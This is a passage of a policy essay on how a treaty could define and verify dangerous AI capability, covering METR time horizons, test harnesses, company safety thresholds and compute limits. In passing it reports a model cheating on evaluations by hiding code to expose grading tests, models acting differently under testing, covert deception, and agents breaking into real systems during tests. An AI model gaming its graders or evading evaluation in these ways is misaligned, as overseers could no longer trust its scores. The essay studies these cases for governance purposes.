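Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have already found a way to put a number on "long". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon. This is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give models the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates a model's success to human time. In simplified form,

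chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1 (invented figures), the model completes 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks.

A limit therefore has to specify a success rate as well as a task length. This model would be under a 10-hour limit at 80 per cent success but over it at 50 per cent. Even a low success rate may be dangerous, because the developer can run the model repeatedly. At about 20 per cent success on a 48-hour task, the model has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

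The estimate also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite and changed its testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, although the models had not changed.

METR's suite consists of software tasks, and everyday research is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 35 per cent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon below four hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Success at OpenAI also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing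 some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks and badly overstate what models can do in real work. He may be right, but OpenAI's figures are one company's estimates about its own projects, and foreign inspectors could not reproduce them.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is probably a better test of research ability than a coding exercise, but the score depends on the opinion of METR's staff, which a hostile government need not accept. As with oil tankers, negotiators would have to choose between measuring what they care about and measuring what an inspector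 can check.

### Drawing out the ability

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that testers run it in. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

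| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also showed a large difference. Under the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

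If a treaty set a limit of 80 per cent on this test, Astra would be legal under one harness and banned under the other. ARC Prize regards both scores as valid, because the standard harness compares models on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage had mixed the two harnesses by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard one.

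The higher score matters more for a treaty about danger, because a developer who wanted to use the ability would choose the setup that produced it. But nobody can be sure they have found the best setup. Russia raised a similar problem in the ABM talks when it argued that an untested interceptor might still stop strategic missiles. One practical answer would be to fix a budget and a harness for each test and let any party submit a better harness. Rivals of the inspected state would have a reason to submit one, even though the state itself would not.

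### Scoring the results

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. Sometimes the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it.

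METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts discarded or counted as successes. The last column below applies a hypothetical treaty limit of 40 hours, about one working week.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Over a 40-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
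| Success | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range | Yes |

So the same test results put the model over the limit or under it, depending only on how testers count cheating. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

There is a fair case for counting cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer to a research problem has not done the research. But the theft does not show that the model could not have found the answer honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but this left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes is hard to defend as a measure of research ability, although the break-ins are evidence of hacking skill. If a company in one country had built the model, that country's government would cite the figure of 11.3 hours, while a rival government could cite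 71 hours.

The two governments could settle this in advance with a rule, such as requiring testers to close the loophole and rerun the task. That would help, but testers would still have to catch the cheating. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If cheating counted as failure, a state could lower its model's score by writing instructions that made cheating more likely.

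METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be a weak basis for a finding against a state. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

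### Stating the error

Even if everyone agreed to count cheating as failure, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol would run from 5 to 40 hours. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the times humans need for those are more often guesses.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 11.3 hours could become 4.9 or 26. Equal multiples of the horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models,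 so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A treaty has to specify which end of the interval to compare with the limit. If accusers must show that even the low end exceeds 40 hours, neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is in breach, and the 71-hour estimate would not help the accusers because its low end is 13. If the developer must show that the high end is below 40, Opus 4.6 fails. Righetti disagreed with Miotti and Wasil over this same choice of standard of proof. The choice matters much less when a model is far from the limit. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so it would have passed under either standard.

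Comparing models with each other can reduce the error. ErnestScribbler found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, because an error in the human times shifts all the models' horizons together. A treaty could therefore limit new models to, for example, twice the horizon of a named reference model on the same tasks. But models differ in how often they cheat, so errors from cheating would not cancel out.

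Some dangerous capabilities depend on what a model helps people do, so testers have to measure people's performance as well as the model's. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They chose models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

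In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of people completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence across tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced a novice's chance of success, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

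The trial was too small to show whether a treaty banning any model that doubled a novice's chances would cover these models. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Hong and colleagues also published their results about six months after the trial ended, when developers had already released newer models, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models can do.

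Even an exact measurement of a model's abilities would not show how dangerous it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear engineers can specify how a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose AI model can go wrong in too many ways to list. They found no consensus on the best method for estimating AI risks. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them, and companies set different capability thresholds.

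### Models that outsiders cannot run

Models that anyone can download are the easiest to test. In July 2026, British and American government institutes jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is now available to download, so a foreign government can repeat such tests without asking the Chinese government.

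A ban on capabilities would also have to cover models that nobody outside the developer can run. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a state could keep a military model secret permanently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models. In November 2026 METR reported on a deeper investigation inside Anthropic, which found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up overall, apart from one jump. With the internal models included, Anthropic's recent progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before.

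That investigation took four researchers 11 weeks, with the company's cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and that such access still depends on company policy. A government hiding a breach would cooperate less. It could give inspectors a weaker model and claim it had nothing better, as Russia could leave Novichok agents out of its declared stockpile. Models may also behave differently during tests. Inspectors could not tell from a precise definition of a capability whether they had been given the right model.

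### When one success is enough

The argument so far applies best to abilities that come in degrees. For other abilities, a single demonstration can be enough to prove that a model has them. If a model breaks into a well-defended network without help, evaluators don't need a confidence interval to conclude that it can.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs tests of this kind on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it announced results for the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

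Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. A model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The models had to take control of the research network by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They either obtained the hash or did not, so the test was much easier to score than a research project. The tests were also fairly cheap. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

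A state could still dispute the finding. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it intended. A government could argue that its model had never broken in from outside. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The test therefore supports a narrow threshold, such as taking over this network from this starting point, much better than a broad one, such as "able to attack critical infrastructure".

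A test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a failed test can't certify that the model is safely below it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have done better in another harness or with more time, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Testing also carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents with internet access acted against real people during an earlier cyber evaluation. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October. If a treaty relied on a single laboratory, nobody could show a breach during a pause like that.

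### Setting the limit low

For abilities that come in degrees, a treaty can allow for some of the measurement error by setting its limit below the level considered dangerous. Suppose experts think the real danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours. When METR counted cheating as failure, the top of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval was about 3.5 times its estimate. Dividing 40 by 3.5 gives about 11, so the two governments could ban any model with an estimated horizon above 11 hours. A model that passed would probably have a true horizon below 40 hours.

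This margin would require states to forgo some technology. In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so on that trend an 11-hour limit would bind about eight months before a 40-hour one. Some governments might accept that delay if they took the danger seriously.

Covering the dispute over cheating would take a much larger margin. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 24 times the lowest. To allow for an error that large, the governments would have to set the limit at about 1 hour 40 minutes, which would bind about 20 months early. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR considered low-risk, would already have exceeded it. Negotiators would do better to agree in advance on how to score cheating and reserve the margin for the error that no rule can remove.

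## Has vague wording already let AI developers avoid their commitments?

AI developers have promised to restrain dangerous models, and California has made some of those promises enforceable. The record is short, but it gives some evidence of how companies behave when a threshold is vague.

A company writes and interprets its own promises and can change them without anyone's agreement, while a state that dislikes a treaty must either persuade the other parties to change it or withdraw. But companies answer to courts and prosecutors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on its safety rules for testing and any complaints about missing safeguards (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Few of the treaties discussed so far let anyone demand a government's internal files.

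### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

According to Jackson and colleagues, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each developer chooses its own thresholds, so choosing lenient ones would hardly break this promise. METR reviewed twelve published safety policies in December 2025 and found that nine contained capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

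Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold (category dropped in February 2026) | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities |
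| Biological weapons (lower level) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Helps people with low to medium resources add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| Automated AI research | Doubles the rate of AI progress | AI progress "substantially accelerating" | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

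OpenAI's cyberattack threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would probably follow. A model that can automate attacks on well-defended networks would reach OpenAI's "High" level even if its developer gave it only to twenty vetted banks, but that restriction might keep it below Google DeepMind's threshold. The three companies agree most closely on the lower biological threshold, though only in the adjectives they use to describe it. They also rely heavily on private tests, so outsiders often can't check whether a model has reached a threshold.

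### A proposed common minimum

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert these phrases into minimum thresholds for every company. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In their model of ordinary cybercrime, for instance, criminals make 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords, 10 per cent succeed and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. The harm due to AI is the difference between the totals with and without it. They estimate that giving the public a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of cybercrime a year, mostly from simple frauds. They acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own guesses, and the estimate leaves out any help AI gives to defenders.

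They sensibly base the cyber threshold on a test rather than on this figure. They propose that developers add safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, using a fixed test setup and at most 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Models released before 2026 never completed the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

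To guard against flukes, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row and so escaping the rule. The leading models have since solved much harder tests, so this threshold would no longer distinguish between them. Anterola and colleagues also want higher thresholds for finding new vulnerabilities and for breaking into well-defended targets.

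They could not produce a threshold for biological weapons. No existing test covers the whole process of making and using such a weapon, and sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check an estimate against real cases.

One proposed threshold for automated research is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This reconciles Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's. A company progressing at twice the earlier rate gains an extra year of progress in a year, while a company progressing at five times that earlier rate gains four extra months each month and so gains the extra year in three months.

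By their calculation, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend in the four and a half months before Mythos Preview. That rate is below the proposed minimum but above the doubling in Anthropic's own policy. It doesn't show that Anthropic crossed its threshold, because Anthropic measures the doubling over a year and considers whether automation plausibly caused much of it. At that pace, Anthropic had gained about seven extra months of progress, while a doubling sustained for a year would add twelve.

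A common minimum would make companies easier to compare, but nobody could yet enforce it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI has also called for shared thresholds but did not specify the first one.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, and treated it as its first model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had omitted safeguards its own framework required at that level. Such an omission could violate SB 53, a California law that took effect in January and requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

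The dispute is over one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no exceptions. But the risk column beside it mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards apply only to a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

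OpenAI's reading is possible because the heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", which gives some reason to match them with the risks in the next column. But the Midas Project's reading is more natural. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". One extra clause would have made clear which reading was intended.

The timing counts against OpenAI. It explained its reading of the framework in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous. There is no sign that it had announced this reading before it needed to rely on it.

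OpenAI also used two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model's cyber capability as High because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the ability. Under the first standard, OpenAI would have needed good tests to rule out long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust ones. It also described some of the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The choice of standard mattered because OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on those safeguards.

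In OpenAI's defence, its monitoring suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave, and outside testers at Apollo Research found low but nonzero rates of covert deception. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The ambiguous wording gave OpenAI its defence, but I think the lack of outside oversight mattered more. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. Its Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI leaders, and senior management can reject the group's recommendations. An independent reviewer could have settled what the rule meant before the release, even with the same table. It is also unclear how strong the internal checks still are. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes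 (covered in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic openly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before February 2026, the policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as an area that might need stronger safeguards, but described the exact threshold as "not clear at present". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's goal of determining the threshold in a future version. The February version instead dropped the category, along with Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

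Anthropic's reason was that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the overall danger depends on several developers. If Anthropic paused while its rivals continued, it would bear the whole burden and the world might be little safer. This is a serious argument, and governments have used similar ones about cutting emissions, but it is also convenient for a company competing with those rivals.

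Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards for that level, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to trigger. A company can restrict a model without a written rule, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI was more careful.

Competition explains Anthropic's rewrite better than vague wording does. Anthropic had never defined its cyber threshold, so nobody could show that it had dropped the category to avoid a duty it already had. But it could have deleted a precise threshold just as easily, because it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

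Vagueness played a larger part in how Anthropic applied its upper biological threshold, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that if the wording was taken "at face value", Claude Opus 4.7 and many existing models already gave significant help. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because such a literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about. It said it would probably revise the text.

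Anthropic may well be right. A good textbook also helps an expert team significantly, and nobody would call it a catastrophic risk. Anthropic also published the reading that best supports its critics, which suggests good faith. Still, an outside body applying the same words might have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

An uncertain threshold can also make a developer more cautious. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and 15 simulated attacks on networks. It was the first model to reach the required level on all three, and it completed 12 of the simulated attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In a separate test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an outside security firm, the model solved none of the challenges.

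OpenAI therefore had a decent case for rating the model below High. Instead, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence either way and would apply the safeguards because it could not rule High out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not mention this uncertainty when he called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The rating led OpenAI to monitor users for signs of hacking and to require frequent users of the riskier functions to prove their identity. Anthropic and OpenAI had both made similar precautionary decisions about biological weapons in 2025.

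A High rating does fairly little harm to OpenAI's business, because it can still sell the model. The next level, Critical, could do much more. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical but paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra work was still on hold on 18 August, until OpenAI could move it to the new security standard. OpenAI was therefore cautious even when this delayed its own work.

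OpenAI's written rule for Critical models requires it to halt further development only until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI specifies these itself, it decides when the halt ends. In September it classified Astra as Critical and began a limited release within days. It had also begun rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the old thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

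Incentives probably mattered most in OpenAI's decision to pause Astra, which it announced less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in, when another accident would have been very damaging. The wording allowed OpenAI to be cautious, but nothing required it to be, and in February it had resolved its doubts about autonomy less cautiously. A treaty could require such caution by adopting Miotti and Wasil's standard of proof, which puts the burden on the developer, though this would sometimes restrict harmless models.

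### Numbers in California and adjectives in Washington

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and caused $5 billion in damage would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI says its safeguards address many smaller harms too.

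The numerical thresholds leave some gaps. The law covers risks that "materially" contribute to such harm, and if a model did a tenth of the work in a fatal attack, lawyers could argue over whether that was material. The single-incident rule also excludes harm that is large only when added up across incidents. A million frauds of $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, but none would count as a catastrophe.

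More importantly, the state does not enforce the numbers against a dangerous model. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less or by wording its commitments more vaguely. Still, prosecutors can enforce the framework, and the law prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

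Proposals for federal law are less exact. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for legislation that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its provisions on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. OpenAI had already put figures on "severe harm" in its own framework and could have offered them to Congress as a starting point.

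Khan also doubts that lawmakers could quickly fill such gaps. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident still wasn't settled. OpenAI's blueprint would also override state laws on frontier safety. If Congress did that before the federal definitions and tests were written, California's rules could disappear before their replacement worked.

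A better definition of "severe risk" would not be enough to stop a dangerous release under this blueprint, because the government's evaluators could not block a model. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. The definition of failure would matter much more under that plan, since a company could lose a product over it.

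## Could a limit on computing power replace a definition of dangerous capability?

A limit on training compute would let negotiators avoid phrases such as "severe risk". Inspectors would count the operations a developer used to train a model and compare the total with the limit, without having to agree on what the model can do. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, say they would rather limit capabilities directly. They chose compute as "an available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

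### Why drafters like compute

A compute limit is attractive mainly because a model's compute is easier to know in advance than its capabilities. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. A developer can estimate compute before training by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the EU's AI Act also assume that companies will know, before they finish a model, that it will cross the Act's compute threshold.

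Compute also depends on chips, which inspectors can count and which few companies make. Belfield compares chips with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that restricts nuclear exports. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Compute has also tracked ability fairly well in the past. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, a far weaker model.

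Counting operations still requires rules, as weighing cruisers did. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, and they perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second. If a treaty let developers count two 8-bit operations as one, they could halve their reported totals. The draft agreement prevents this by using whichever count is higher. Under that rule, an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its rated speed performs about 10¹⁵ countable operations a second. The 16 chips that the draft lets people keep unmonitored would therefore need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

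### How inspectors would check the limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing forbidden training on chips in monitored data centres, bringing new chips under monitoring as factories make them, and finding hidden existing chips.

For the first task, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that could back each other up. One uses security features inside the chips to record what the chips do. Two use separate devices: one intercepts the data that chips send each other, and the other measures quantities such as power use. Inspectors would compare those readings with the work the operator had declared. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff, and could also help find hidden chips.

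Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance on its own. But engineers have not yet built or stress-tested much of the technology, and until they do, a determined government could probably evade it. The methods that rely on people are available sooner, though they may fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well.

The second task looks manageable while so few factories can make advanced chips, because governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to fail first. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but about a million chips could remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

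The table shows their account of what would be visible by satellite, alongside how long each site would take to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| H100s or equivalent | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | About 12 days |
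| 100 | Nothing distinctive, since it all fits in a 12-metre container | About 4 months |

Satellites can reliably identify only the largest of these sites, and only if nobody disguises them. The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is therefore far too low for satellites alone to enforce. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for bigger projects, which use thousands of chips for months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit.

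Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Inspectors could also follow up tips. But under the draft, a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Like the equipment rules for oil tankers, a compute limit regulates something physical that an inspector can recognise, but tankers have to come into port, where they can be inspected, while a hidden computing site has to be found first.

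### Europe's presumption

The EU already uses a compute threshold, though not as a ban. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. In December 2024, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such training at tens of millions of euros.

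A company can rebut the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk despite its compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a reprint of the relevant annex, lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the size of the training data among the factors the Commission must consider.

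So the EU used compute to assign the burden of proof, not to replace a definition of dangerous capability. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the company has to show that its model is not risky enough to count, and below it the Commission has to show that the model is. This is a sensible use of a rough proxy, because an error in either direction can be corrected. But correcting an error requires evaluating the model's capabilities, which leads to disputes over harnesses and scoring. In the EU, the Commission can settle those disputes, while two rival governments would have to settle them with each other.

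The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require rewriting the AI Act, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵.

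France and Germany want the Commission to raise the threshold, to spare their own companies some regulation. Raising it would make sense if the purpose were to single out the few most advanced models, since leading developers use more compute every year. Belfield also says compute thresholds should rise over time. But a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Article 51 refers both to "algorithmic improvements", which would justify a lower number, and to reflecting "the state of the art", which could justify a higher one. Treaty drafters would need to choose between these purposes before choosing a number.

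### What a fixed limit would allow after two years

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues rely on that figure but warn that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

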